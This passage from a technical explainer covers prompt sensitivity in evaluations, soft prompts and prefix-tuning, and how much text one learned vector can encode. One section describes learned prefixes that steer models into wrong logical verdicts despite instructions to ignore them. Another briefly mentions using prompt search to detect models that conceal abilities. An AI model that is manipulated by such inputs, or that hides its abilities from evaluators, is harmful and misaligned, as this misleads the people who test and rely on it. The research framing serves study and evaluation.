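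### Another task, worse answers or missed answers

When accuracy drops after a prompt change, the model may be doing a different task, doing the same task less well, or giving its answers in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize. Researchers can usually tell which by reading the outputs, but not from the accuracy figure alone.

Suppose a model has to label 100 film reviews as positive or negative, and a scoring program accepts an answer only if it begins with one of those two words. A person then reads all the outputs and records whether the model judged each review positive or negative. The results in this table are invented.

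| Prompt | Right according to the program | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict | Same verdict as with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 | – |
| B | 41 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 76 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 | 95 | 5 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 84 |

With prompt B, the model often writes "This review is negative", and the scoring program misses 49 correct answers. The model's verdicts are the same as with prompt A, so a better scorer removes the whole difference. With prompt C, the verdicts themselves are worse, with 22 changing from right to wrong and only 2 from wrong to right. With prompt D, the model continues the reviews instead of judging them. To confirm that the prompt has selected another task, one would check that the 95 outputs are sensible continuations rather than blank or garbled text, which would just be a failure.

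Prompt E changed the answers on 16 reviews, correcting 8 and making 8 wrong. Accuracy stayed the same, so a table of accuracies would not show these changes.

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) reports a result similar to that of prompt D. It compares minimal prompts, which contain no instruction, with prompts that describe the task and list the possible labels. The table shows the average results over ten prompts of each kind for LLaMA-3.1-8B, before any instruction tuning, on SST-2.

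| | Minimal prompts | Prompts with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the model's text | 4.1% | 72.7% |
| Accuracy by probability ranking | 69.2% | 85.4% |
| Average probability of "negative" | 0.6% | 22.8% |
| Average probability of "positive" | 1.9% | 29.8% |

Under minimal prompts, the models often kept describing the film instead of giving a verdict. Probability ranking hides this because it picks the more probable verdict even when the model is very unlikely to write either one, so a small difference between two tiny probabilities decides the answer. Pecher and colleagues could still read the right label from activations in the middle layers under either kind of prompt, so the model had much of the necessary information even when it wrote no verdict.

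The ten prompts with an added instruction still had a standard deviation of 21 points when scored from the text. Adding two solved examples per label helped most consistently. With these examples, the instruction-tuned version of the same model reached 95.1% by probability ranking under minimal prompts, and the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points.

It can also be hard to tell an answer in the wrong form from no answer at all. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a mathematics test whose prompt told models to put the answer in a box and showed the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder. Some outputs had no box, and others had a box with the placeholder still in it. A more lenient scorer might find a number outside a box, but it can't recover one the model never wrote. On one set of problems, these two failures accounted for all the gains of a technique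 that had seemed to improve the models' mathematics.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity. They tested four open models and three from OpenAI and Google on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates differed in their instructions, their option numbering and how they asked for an answer. For example, one ended with "Response:" and another asked for "The answer is [choice]". They scored the outputs by the usual rules, which for multiple-choice questions meant comparing the probabilities of the options. They also had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare each written answer with the correct one.

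On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The ranking of the models also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this by the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template ranks the models identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

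| Benchmark | Rank correlation, fixed rules | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The correlations for the first three benchmarks cover the four open models, and those for MATH cover all seven. On MATH, the rules were as stable as the judge because they treat equivalent mathematical expressions as the same answer. A good scoring program can therefore give stable results without a language model.

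The last column comes from human readers, who marked the answers of one model per benchmark to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions were either always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But for the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this was true of almost half. Gains and losses can also cancel out in the average, as with the invented prompt E. Gemma-2 scored a steady 90% on ARC-Challenge, although its answers to 7 of the 50 sampled questions changed between right and wrong.

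Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found a similar pattern in four models. On average, 54% of the variability in results on individual examples came from the interaction between the template and the example, and a single template was rarely the best or worst for all examples. Sadrieh nearly halved this variability with a training method that handles conflicts between the updates for different phrasings, but this method changes the model's weights.

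Rigid scoring evidently also exaggerated the sensitivity of the older LLaMA-2-7B chat model. When Hua and colleagues rescored it, its average rose from 37.1% to 55.9% and the standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points. That does not fully explain the results of Sclar and colleagues, who included solved examples in every prompt to the LLaMA-2 models and changed the format instead of paraphrasing.

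Judges can also be unreliable. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, the judge agreed closely with human readers on most benchmarks, but less well on NarrativeQA, where the answers are short phrases about stories. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that rewording a judge's prompt changed how often it detected omissions in a chain of reasoning by 59 percentage points. Detecting omissions is harder than comparing an answer with a reference. Some tasks don't need a judge. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), models translate theories into programs, and the experimenters compare the programs' outputs on fixed numerical inputs.

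### Models of 2025 and 2026

The order of examples seems to matter less than it did in 2021. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. They built ten sets of examples for each task and tried each set in ten orders. Reordering a set gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and replacing the set gave 2.3. For GPT-5-nano, reordering gave 2.3 points and replacing gave 2.0. Lu and colleagues had reported standard deviations of 8 to 13 points on SST-2 for all but the largest GPT-3 model. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. *Order Matters* also deserves some caution because its reference list credits Lu and colleagues' paper to other people.

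Changing a single character can have a large effect. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 characters as separators between the solved examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 to 29 points for three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". The question mark was an extreme case, more than four standard deviations below the model's average of 69.3% (standard deviation 8.8).

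These scores alone don't show whether the models chose wrong options or wrote the right ones in an unexpected form. But in a separate lookup task, the better separators made the models attend more to the key tokens in the examples, which suggests that the form of the answers doesn't explain the whole effect. Telling the model in the prompt which character separates the examples also helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

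In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), changing the prompt clearly changed GPT-5.4's answers to legal questions. In one yes-or-no task, about half the right answers were "yes". Under the standard prompt with solved examples, the model answered "yes" 98.7% of the time, so its accuracy cannot have been much above 50%. Under a simpler prompt without examples, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time and got 143 of 154 questions right. A more lenient scorer would not have raised the first score, because "yes" was already a valid answer. Removing the examples is a bigger change than removing a colon, but the failure resembles the way GPT-2 favored one label in the work of Lu and colleagues.

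Spelling mistakes also still matter. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 14.7 points in its thinking mode, where it reasons before answering. Accuracy fell most on grade-school mathematics problems. The samples were small, with 100 questions each, and unlike a change of format, a typing error can remove information the model needs.

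*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3% and 88.7% on hard mathematics problems when they could reason freely, but their scores diverged sharply when they had to follow a set output format. According to the survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), instruction-tuned models depend less on carefully chosen examples than GPT-3 did, but they are still sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format and the tools available.

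### Why a prompt is hard to improve step by step

If similar formats gave similar results, one could improve a hard prompt by making small changes one at a time and keeping those that help. Sclar and colleagues tested this with chains of three formats, each one change away from the one before. If similar formats did give similar results, accuracy would often rise twice or fall twice along a chain. It did so in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for other tasks, close to the 33.3% expected if the three values were in random order. By this measure, a helpful change is no sign that the next one will help too.

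Trying many prompts and keeping the best one works better. In *Order Matters*, testing 16 to 32 random orders on labelled examples recovered over 98% of the best order's accuracy on classification tasks. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than an average order on another, so each new task needs its own search and labelled examples.

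## Prompt tuning: one learned prefix for each task

Prompt tuning improves the numbers in a soft prompt step by step. At each step, a training program calculates which way to move each number to make the right answer more likely, which it can't do with the wording of a hard prompt. Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on frozen T5 models of five sizes, from 77 million to 11 billion weights.

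### Training the vectors

T5 has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. An input of $n$ tokens enters the encoder as a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, one input embedding per row. The soft prompt is a second matrix $P$ with $p$ rows of the same width. The program stacks $P$ on top of $X$ and runs the network on all $p+n$ rows. If $Y$ is the correct output, the loss is

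$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\log \Pr\big(Y \mid [P;X]\big).$$

Suppose $X$ is the sentence "I didn't enjoy the movie" and the correct output is "negative". If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, it is only 0.11. The program calculates how the loss depends on each number in $P$ and takes a small step downhill:

$$P \leftarrow P - \eta\,\nabla_P\,\mathcal{L}(P).$$

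This is the simplest version of the update, and Lester and colleagues used an optimiser that also rescales the steps.

The learning rate $\eta$ controls the size of the steps. Lester and colleagues set it to 0.3, 300 times the rate they used for fine-tuning. Lester and Constant (2022) say in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* that this large value was important for good results. Training took 30,000 steps with 32 examples in each.

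The default prompt had 100 vectors. In T5-XXL, the largest model, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the prompt has 409,600 parameters, or about 0.004% of the model's 11.1 billion. The last column of this table shows how long a prompt had to train on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, to come within 1% of its typical final score.

| T5 model | Weights | Numbers per vector | Numbers in 100 vectors | Share of the model | Training time |
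|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 77 million | 512 | 51,200 | 0.066% | 16 minutes |
| Base | 248 million | 768 | 76,800 | 0.031% | 30 minutes |
| Large | 783 million | 1,024 | 102,400 | 0.013% | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| XL | 2.8 billion | 2,048 | 204,800 | 0.007% | 3 hours 35 minutes |
| XXL | 11.1 billion | 4,096 | 409,600 | 0.004% | 3 hours 51 minutes |

The three larger models ran on 16 of Google's TPU chips and the two smaller ones on four chips of an older type, so the times are not directly comparable.

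A full copy of T5-XXL takes up 42 gigabytes, while a soft prompt takes up 1.6 megabytes at four bytes per number. Eight fine-tuned copies for eight tasks would need about 336 gigabytes, while eight prompts add 13 megabytes to a single copy. Since one batch can mix prompts for different tasks, it can also hold several prompts for the same task, and their answers can be combined by majority vote. On SuperGLUE, five prompts for T5-XXL averaged 90.5 individually and scored 91.3 when combined.

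### Scores at different model sizes

Lester and colleagues trained a separate prompt for each of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. In the smaller models, prompt tuning scored below full fine-tuning, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In T5-XXL, prompt tuning matched even the stronger of two fine-tuning baselines, the one that trained a single model on all the tasks together.

Prompt tuning also compared well with the few-shot prompts that Brown and colleagues wrote for GPT-3. T5-Small with a soft prompt matched a GPT-3 model over 16 times its size, and T5-Large with a soft prompt beat the full GPT-3, which is over 220 times its size. This comparison favours the soft prompts, because they were trained on each task's whole training set, which had between 250 and about 100,000 examples. Lester and Constant point out that a text prompt typically has room for fewer than 50.

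Lester and colleagues also tried GPT-3's written prompts on T5, and it scored far below GPT-3 models of similar size. T5 did much better with the learned vectors, although other written prompts might have worked better than GPT-3's.

The reported scores are probably a little too high, because Lester and colleagues stopped training when a prompt did best on the development questions and then reported scores on those same questions. One of the eight tasks has only 56 development questions, so a few lucky answers can visibly raise its score.

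### What the largest model can do without

Lester and colleagues varied the prompt's length and starting values, and the model's earlier training. T5-XXL performed well in nearly every setting, while the smaller models did so only in favourable ones.

"The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning" tested prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most models needed more than one vector to do well, and none gained much beyond 20. Going past 100 seemed slightly harmful for the larger models. T5-XXL already gave strong results with one vector of 4,096 numbers. Lester and Constant suggest that a larger model needs less of a "push" towards a task. This fits the result but doesn't explain why a larger model needs less.

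The starting values could be random, the embeddings of common words, or the embeddings of the task's possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". Starting from the answers worked best. The choice made a large difference in small models and none in T5-XXL.

The model's earlier training made the most striking difference. T5 had learned by filling gaps in text. Given "Thank you … me to your party … week", it had to write "for inviting" and "last", with a special marker before each piece. It had therefore never read ordinary text without markers or written an answer that didn't begin with one. Fine-tuning can easily correct this by changing the decoder's weights, but Lester and colleagues suspected that correcting it with a prompt would be much harder.

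They were right about the middle-sized models. On many tasks, Base, Large and XL never learned to write a valid label and scored 0%. Their most common errors were copying part of the input and writing nothing. T5-Small did better than all three. Repeated runs gave nearly the same scores, so this wasn't due to chance. Adding a marker to the target answers hardly helped.

Training T5 further to continue ordinary text, for up to a tenth as many steps as its original training, made prompt tuning work reliably at every size. Most sizes needed this extra training. It changes the weights, but only once, and the same model then stays frozen for every task.

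### Questions from other domains

Since a soft prompt doesn't change the model's weights, it might be less likely than fine-tuning to pick up quirks of the training data. Lester and colleagues trained T5 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, then tested it on questions from other sources without further training. The scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one.

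| Test set | Source of the texts | Fine-tuning | Soft prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | biomedical texts | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | films | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

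Lester and colleagues conclude that prompt tuning transfers better than fine-tuning, especially to distant domains. The evidence rests heavily on TextbookQA. On the other five new datasets, fine-tuning averages 72.8 and soft prompts 72.7. In a second test, they trained T5 to recognise duplicate questions, then tested it on whether two news sentences meant the same thing. The soft prompt was right on 76.3% of pairs and the fine-tuned model on 73.1%. When the tasks were swapped, the two methods scored nearly the same.

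Prefix-tuning showed a similar advantage. Li and Liang trained GPT-2 to turn lists of facts into sentences and tested it on categories of facts that were not in the training examples. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how much of a text's wording matches reference texts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The medium-sized GPT-2 scored 45.6 with a prefix and 27.7 after fine-tuning. The large version's scores were closer, at 47.7 and 43.1. Adapters, which are small trained layers inserted between frozen ones, did as well as prefixes. This suggests that the benefit comes from preserving the original weights rather than from anything special about prompts, but Li and Liang leave the reason open.

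### Words near the learned vectors

A soft prompt has no readable text, but its learned vectors can be compared with the embeddings of real tokens. Lester and colleagues ranked all the tokens by their cosine distance from each learned vector, a measure that compares direction and ignores length. The five nearest tokens often formed a tight group, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The tokens nearest to random vectors did not form such groups.

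Some neighbours were related to the task. Vectors that started as answer labels often stayed close to those labels, and prompts that started from other values frequently moved towards them. For BoolQ, where about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science, words such as "science", "technology" and "engineering" were often among the neighbours. One role of the prompt may be to prepare the model for a subject area.

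However, the nearest words did not form an instruction when read in order. In long prompts, several vectors often had the same neighbours, so the prompt may have had more capacity than the task required. The neighbours are also weak evidence of what a vector does, because the network responds to the whole vector, including the part that no nearby word shares.

### Vectors at every layer

Li and Liang tested how much prefix-tuning gains from its vectors in the deeper layers. They kept GPT-2 Medium (345 million weights) and a task of describing restaurants from tables of facts, but learned vectors only at the input, which amounts to prompt tuning.

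| What they learned | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| Full prefix, at every layer | 69.7 |
| 1 vector at the input | 48.1 |
| 10 vectors at the input | 62.2 |
| 20 vectors at the input | 61.9 |
| 1 position at every layer, between the table and the description | 67.9 |
| All weights (fine-tuning) | 68.2 |

Doubling the number of input vectors from 10 to 20 did not raise BLEU, so having too few trainable parameters at the input doesn't seem to be the main problem. One position with its own values at every layer did better than 20 input vectors. That position came after the table, so the causal mask prevented it from changing how the model read the table. It could affect only how the model wrote the description, which probably explains why it scored slightly below the full prefix.

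The full prefix sometimes did worse than fine-tuning. Li and Liang tested both on summarising news articles with BART, an encoder-decoder model. Fine-tuning scored 37.3 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference. A prefix with 2% as many numbers as the model scored 36.1, and one with 0.1% scored 35.1. Summaries also needed longer prefixes. Scores rose up to about 200 positions, compared with 10 for the restaurant tables, and then fell slightly. Prefixes longer than these fitted the training examples better but new examples worse.

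With only 50 to 500 training examples, prefixes outperformed fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU points on average. The prefix's starting values mattered a great deal with so little data. Starting from the activations of relevant words such as "summarization" worked best, but even starting from those of "elephant" worked better than starting from random numbers. With real words, the search starts among activations that the frozen network normally produces.

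P-tuning v2 (Liu and colleagues, 2022) also puts learned vectors into deeper layers. The earlier P-tuning mixed learned vectors with ordinary tokens at the input, and Lester and colleagues note that it also had to change the model's weights to reach strong SuperGLUE scores. Nordby observes in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) that prefix-tuning and P-tuning v2 often perform better than prompt tuning because they reach more of the network.

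Learned input vectors were enough for T5-XXL on SuperGLUE, where most answers are short labels, but not for a much smaller GPT-2 that had to write whole sentences from an unfamiliar table format. The two experiments differ in model size, earlier training and task, so they don't show which of these matters most. A better test would train input vectors and deeper activations on the same tasks in models of several sizes. Plausibly, a large model can compute useful deeper activations from almost any reasonable input vectors, while a small model needs those activations to be trained directly. Training them directly still doesn't make every task learnable, because attention limits what any prefix can do.

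### One vector added to every token

A more recent method changes the input embeddings without adding any positions. Tavares, Semedo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can be Efficiently Steered via Minimal Embedding Layer Transformations*, learn a single vector $b$ and add it to the embedding $e_i$ of every input token:

$$e_i' = e_i + b.$$

The method, called TinyTE, resembles activation steering at the first step of the network, except that training determines the vector. If $b$ is zero, the model behaves exactly as before. A soft prompt has no setting that leaves the model unchanged, because it always adds at least one position.

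The results below compare TinyTE with prompt tuning and LoRA on Llama-3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights. Summaries are scored with ROUGE-L and Czech–English translations with BLEU.

| Method | Numbers learned | Summaries | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 22.5 | 19.7 |
| Soft prompt, one vector | 4,096 | 33.8 | 29.2 |
| Soft prompt, two vectors | 8,192 | 33.9 | 29.2 |
| TinyTE | 4,096 | 36.2 | 27.3 |
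| TinyTE and a one-vector soft prompt | 8,192 | 36.0 | 27.7 |
| Separate changes to all token embeddings | 525 million | 37.1 | 24.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 23 million | 39.0 | 27.7 |

On summaries, LoRA beat the better soft prompt by 4 to 6 points on all three models that Tavares and colleagues tested. On translation, it led by 2 points on Qwen-2.5 and was almost level on Gemma-2, but the soft prompts did better on Llama-3.1. These soft prompts had only one or two vectors, far fewer than the 100 that Lester and colleagues used by default. The comparison shows what each method achieves with a few thousand numbers, and it may underestimate prompt tuning in general.

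Learning more numbers did not always improve results. On translation, learning a separate change to each token's embedding took 525 million numbers and scored lower than TinyTE, which makes the same change to every embedding and learns only 4,096. Since the separate changes could all have matched TinyTE's, a solution at least as good existed, and training either failed to find it or overfitted.

Some of the gains probably come from getting the model to write only the answer. Before training, Gemma-2's output needed 735 edits for every 100 words of the reference translation, so the model must have written far more than a translation. With TinyTE, the figure fell to 60. BLEU also rose from 6.0 to 24.0, but that could reflect better translation, less surplus text, or both.

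Format also caused trouble for short soft prompts. Tavares and colleagues trained them on five SuperGLUE tasks, including COPA, where the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. On COPA, Gemma-2 answered 81% of the questions correctly without training and none with a one-vector soft prompt. With that prompt, it never produced the right output format, even after 50 passes through the data. This looks like a failure of training rather than a limit on what one vector can do, because the embedding of some ordinary word would probably have lowered accuracy much less. TinyTE reached 63% on COPA. Averaged over the five tasks, Llama-3.1 scored 77.8 without training, 70.7 with a one-vector prompt and 83.9 with TinyTE.

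Scores fell more on long articles with prompt tuning than with TinyTE. With a one-vector prompt, Gemma-2's summaries scored 35.6 for the shortest articles and 23.5 for the longest. With TinyTE, they scored 36.2 and 27.7. This may be because a single prompt position has to compete with hundreds of others for attention, whereas TinyTE changes every position directly, but Tavares and colleagues did not test this explanation.

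To find out why one added vector does so little damage, the researchers erased randomly chosen dimensions of the embeddings. They replaced each dimension's values with their average over the vocabulary, so that it no longer distinguished one token from another. With 20% of the dimensions erased, Qwen-2.5's translations scored 85.6 BLEU against its original translations, while Gemma-2's scored 46.4 against its own. With half erased, Gemma-2's outputs had almost nothing in common with the originals. The embeddings therefore contain some redundancy, but how much depends on the model.

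TinyTE could also make a model follow instructions. Tavares and colleagues applied it to Llama-2-7B, which had no instruction training, and trained about 4,100 numbers on examples of instructions and answers. A GPT-4o judge rated the model's answers about as highly as those produced using LoRA with 20 million numbers. Tavares and colleagues take this as a sign that the frozen model already had the ability. That seems right for most of the ability, since 4,100 numbers can hardly hold much knowledge about how to answer 2,500 different test instructions. But TinyTE did little for very small models or models with narrow training data, and it performed much worse on unfamiliar kinds of input.

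### Counting vectors to measure a capability

If a larger model needs fewer vectors for a task, the number of vectors might indicate how accessible a capability is. Nordby proposes this as a way to evaluate models. Let $L(n)$ be the loss that model $M$ reaches on task data $D$ with the best soft prompt of $n$ vectors, and let $T$ be the highest loss that counts as success. The distance between the model and the capability is then

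$$C(M,D,T) = \min\{\,n : L(n) \le T\,\}.$$

LoRA would be less suitable for this purpose because changing the weights might add a capability that the original model lacked. Trying prompts by hand might instead miss a capability the model has, because a person may not find the prompt that works.

Nordby tested the idea on Pythia, a family of small open models. One task was to repeat a single token indefinitely. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, one vector lowered the loss from 19.1 to 1.8, and four vectors made it almost zero. In a model with 410 million weights, one vector lowered it to 0.16. Predicting chess moves took far more vectors. The smallest model kept improving up to about 512 vectors, and even the best prompt, which used 1,024 vectors on a slightly larger model, rarely produced valid moves. The prompts seem to have made the models imitate the look of chess notation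 without uncovering any real ability to play.

The measure depends on how well the training works. If a prompt of 16 vectors succeeds, 16 are enough, but if it fails, a better search might still find a prompt of 16 that works. The count is therefore best read as an upper limit on the distance. Nordby had a single graphics card and had to stop most runs early. On a task of finding paths through a grid, prompts of 64 vectors sometimes did worse than prompts of 16. Nordby hopes the method could reveal abilities that a future model conceals, but none of these experiments involved a model known to be hiding an ability.

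### Learned vectors against random ones

A soft prompt may change a model's answers by influencing it in a specific way, or just by disturbing it with unfamiliar input. Chen (2026) tested this in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, "All R are Q, and all Q are P, therefore all R are P" is valid because the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

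Chen put 8 or 16 learned vectors in front of logic problems. Chen calls them prefixes, but they enter only at the input, so they are soft prompts. After training, one set made models call valid arguments invalid. Another made them call contradictory sets of statements satisfiable, meaning that all the statements could be true together. These answers would be wrong even if the vectors acted as extra premises, because adding premises can't make a valid argument invalid or remove a contradiction.

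The control was a random prompt with the same number of vectors and the same overall norm. Chen trained and tested the prompts on different logical forms and counted how many of the model's originally correct answers changed. The ranges come from four ways of dividing the forms into training and test sets.

| Model and change | Learned vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, valid to invalid | 91–99% | 0–4% |
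| Gemma 4 31B, contradictory to satisfiable | 43–59% | 3–6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, valid to invalid | 56–94% | 1–24% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, contradictory to satisfiable | 70–92% | 1–8% |

In most cases the random vectors changed almost nothing, so the learned prompts' effect depends on the direction of their vectors and can't be explained by extra positions filled with large, meaningless ones. The exception was one of the four divisions, where the random vectors changed 24% and the learned vectors changed 94%.

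A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any given useful direction, so a single random prompt is a fairly weak baseline. Chen therefore also drew 1,000 random prompts for each change in Qwen3.6 and kept the 20 that worked best on a separate set of problems. On new forms, the selected prompts changed an average of 14% of the valid answers and 2% of the contradictory ones. Choosing among many random prompts appears to help a little, but much less than training does.

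The random control doesn't show how the learned vectors affect the model's reasoning, because a general preference for one answer can produce most of the effect. Only 24 of the 256 logical forms are valid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would change every valid answer and get all the others right. Chen tested this explanation by leaving out the prompt and adding 2 to Qwen3.6's score for the desired answer. This changed 78% of the valid answers and 75% of the contradictory ones, with no new errors on the other problems.

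The learned prompts pushed models toward a meaning rather than a particular letter: they still worked in many tests where "A" meant "valid" in some problems and "invalid" in others. But a prompt trained on one of the two questions had little effect on the other, changing at most about 12% of answers in Qwen3.6. It was also harder to push models from the common answer to the rare one. Learned prompts made Qwen3.6 call 31% to 40% of invalid arguments valid, and Gemma only 18%.

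A constant preference described some models better than others. For Gemma, Chen could use the scores without the prompt to predict the scores with it quite accurately. For the two Qwen models, such predictions often identified which answers would change but not by how much. The prompt's effect evidently depends more on the particular problem for Qwen than for Gemma.

The instructions in these experiments told the models to ignore any text before the problem, including a learned prefix. The learned vectors still worked, and selected prompts also changed answers the models wrote out themselves.

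Prompt tuning's success on SuperGLUE can't all come from making the model prefer one answer. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and exactly half the answers are "yes". Always giving the same answer would score 50%, but soft prompts for T5-XXL averaged 76.2%, so they must have made the frozen model's answer depend on the sentences.

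## How much a single input vector can specify

If a model always picks the most likely next token, a one-token prompt from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can lead to at most $V$ different continuations, and a prompt of $n$ tokens to at most $V^n$. A learned vector can take far more values than there are tokens, but this allows more continuations only if the network responds differently to those values. Petrov and colleagues proved that, in a transformer with suitable weights, a single soft-prompt vector can produce any of the $V^N$ possible sequences of $N$ tokens.

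### A lookup table in one vector

For the proof, they designed the network's weights by hand. The vector $s$ has one number for each position in the output, and each number encodes a token as one of $V$ evenly spaced levels. If $Y_i$ is the number of the token wanted at position $i$, then

$$s = \left(\frac{Y_1-1}{V},\;\dots,\;\frac{Y_N-1}{V}\right).$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens: "the" (1), "film" (2), "was" (3) and "dull" (4). The sentence "the film was dull" becomes the vector (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75). The network finds the third word in four steps:

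1. One attention head copies $s$ from the first position, and another copies a marker for the current position, (0, 0, 1, 0). Their sum is (0, 0.25, 1.5, 0.75).
2. The MLP subtracts 1 from every number and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves (0, 0, 0.5, 0).
3. It adds these numbers up to get $x = 0.5$.
4. The last layer gives token $k$, whose level is $a_k = (k-1)/V$, the score $(2a_k-1)x + \tfrac14 - a_k^2$. This score is highest for the level nearest to $x$, so the network writes "was".

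The network does not use the words it has already generated. It encodes no knowledge of language, and the vector stores the whole text.

A similar network can respond to a user's token. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ ways to assign a response to each token, or 256 when $V$ is four. One hard token could select only four of those 256, but Petrov and colleagues proved that one vector can select any of them. The vector holds one number for each token the user might enter, and the user's token determines which number remains after the subtraction.

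A longer response needs one vector per token. If the user enters two tokens, each number in the vector must encode a complete table of responses to the second token, which takes $V^V$ distinct values for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, which is enough for a vocabulary of six tokens (46,656) but not seven (823,543). The theorem avoids this limit by assuming unlimited precision.

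Petrov and colleagues also counted the outputs of a real model, LLaMA-7B. They used each of its 32,000 tokens alone as a prompt and got 24,426 distinct completions. When they varied one input vector instead, they found 46,812 distinct ten-token sequences, and there may be more. Single-token prompts can give at most 32,000, so the vector can produce outputs that no single token can. But there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token sequences, and finding 46,812 doesn't show that a trained model can produce most of them.

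### Training one vector for one text

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tried to get much longer outputs from trained models. They used prompt tuning with a single text as the entire training set, training one vector to make each token of the text likely given the tokens before it. They initialized each vector randomly and trained it for up to 5,000 steps, which took 10 to 20 minutes for long texts in the larger models. The texts came from old books, fan fiction published after the models' release, and random sequences of words.

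They measured capacity in three ways. Decoding capacity is the length of the longest text for which the model predicts over 99% of the tokens correctly. Token gain is how many more tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector than without it. Information gain is how much the vector lowers the text's cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives the text's tokens lower probabilities. A token with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits to the cross-entropy, and a token with a probability of 1 adds none.

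Suppose a model correctly predicts 40 tokens of a 100-token text on its own, with a cross-entropy of 300 bits. With a trained vector, it predicts all 100, and the cross-entropy falls to 5 bits. The token gain is then 60 and the information gain 295 bits. Decoding capacity would count all 100 tokens, including the 40 the model could already predict.

In the best-known result, a single input vector was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 1,568 tokens of text. The next length tested was 2,048 tokens, so the method's limit lies somewhere between the two. With random words, the same model reached 792 tokens. The maximum was the same for fan fiction as for books, so the vector isn't just a pointer to text the model memorised in training.

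The information gain varied much less across types of text than the number of tokens did. For Llama-3.1-8B, Kuratov and colleagues report 4,866 bits for books, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words. The model could reproduce a text perfectly if the text's cross-entropy was below the model's usual gain. If the cross-entropy was higher, the vector lowered it by about the same amount but did not eliminate it. Random words reach this limit in fewer tokens because the model can predict so few of them.

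### Comparing the results with the upper bound

A vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each can take at most $2^{db}$ different values. If every token is equally likely, specifying one takes $\log_2 V$ bits, so the vector can specify at most

$$L = \frac{d\,b}{\log_2 V}$$

tokens. With 2,048 numbers of 16 bits and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, this is 32,768 divided by 16.97, or about 1,931 tokens.

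The bound of 1,931 applies to Llama-3.2-1B, which reached 512 tokens. It can't be compared with the record of 1,568, which belongs to Llama-3.1-8B. That model's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so its bound is twice as high. The bounds in this table follow from the formula, and the other columns give the decoding capacities that Kuratov and colleagues measured.

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Upper bound in tokens | Longest book text | Longest random text |
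|---|---|---|---|---|
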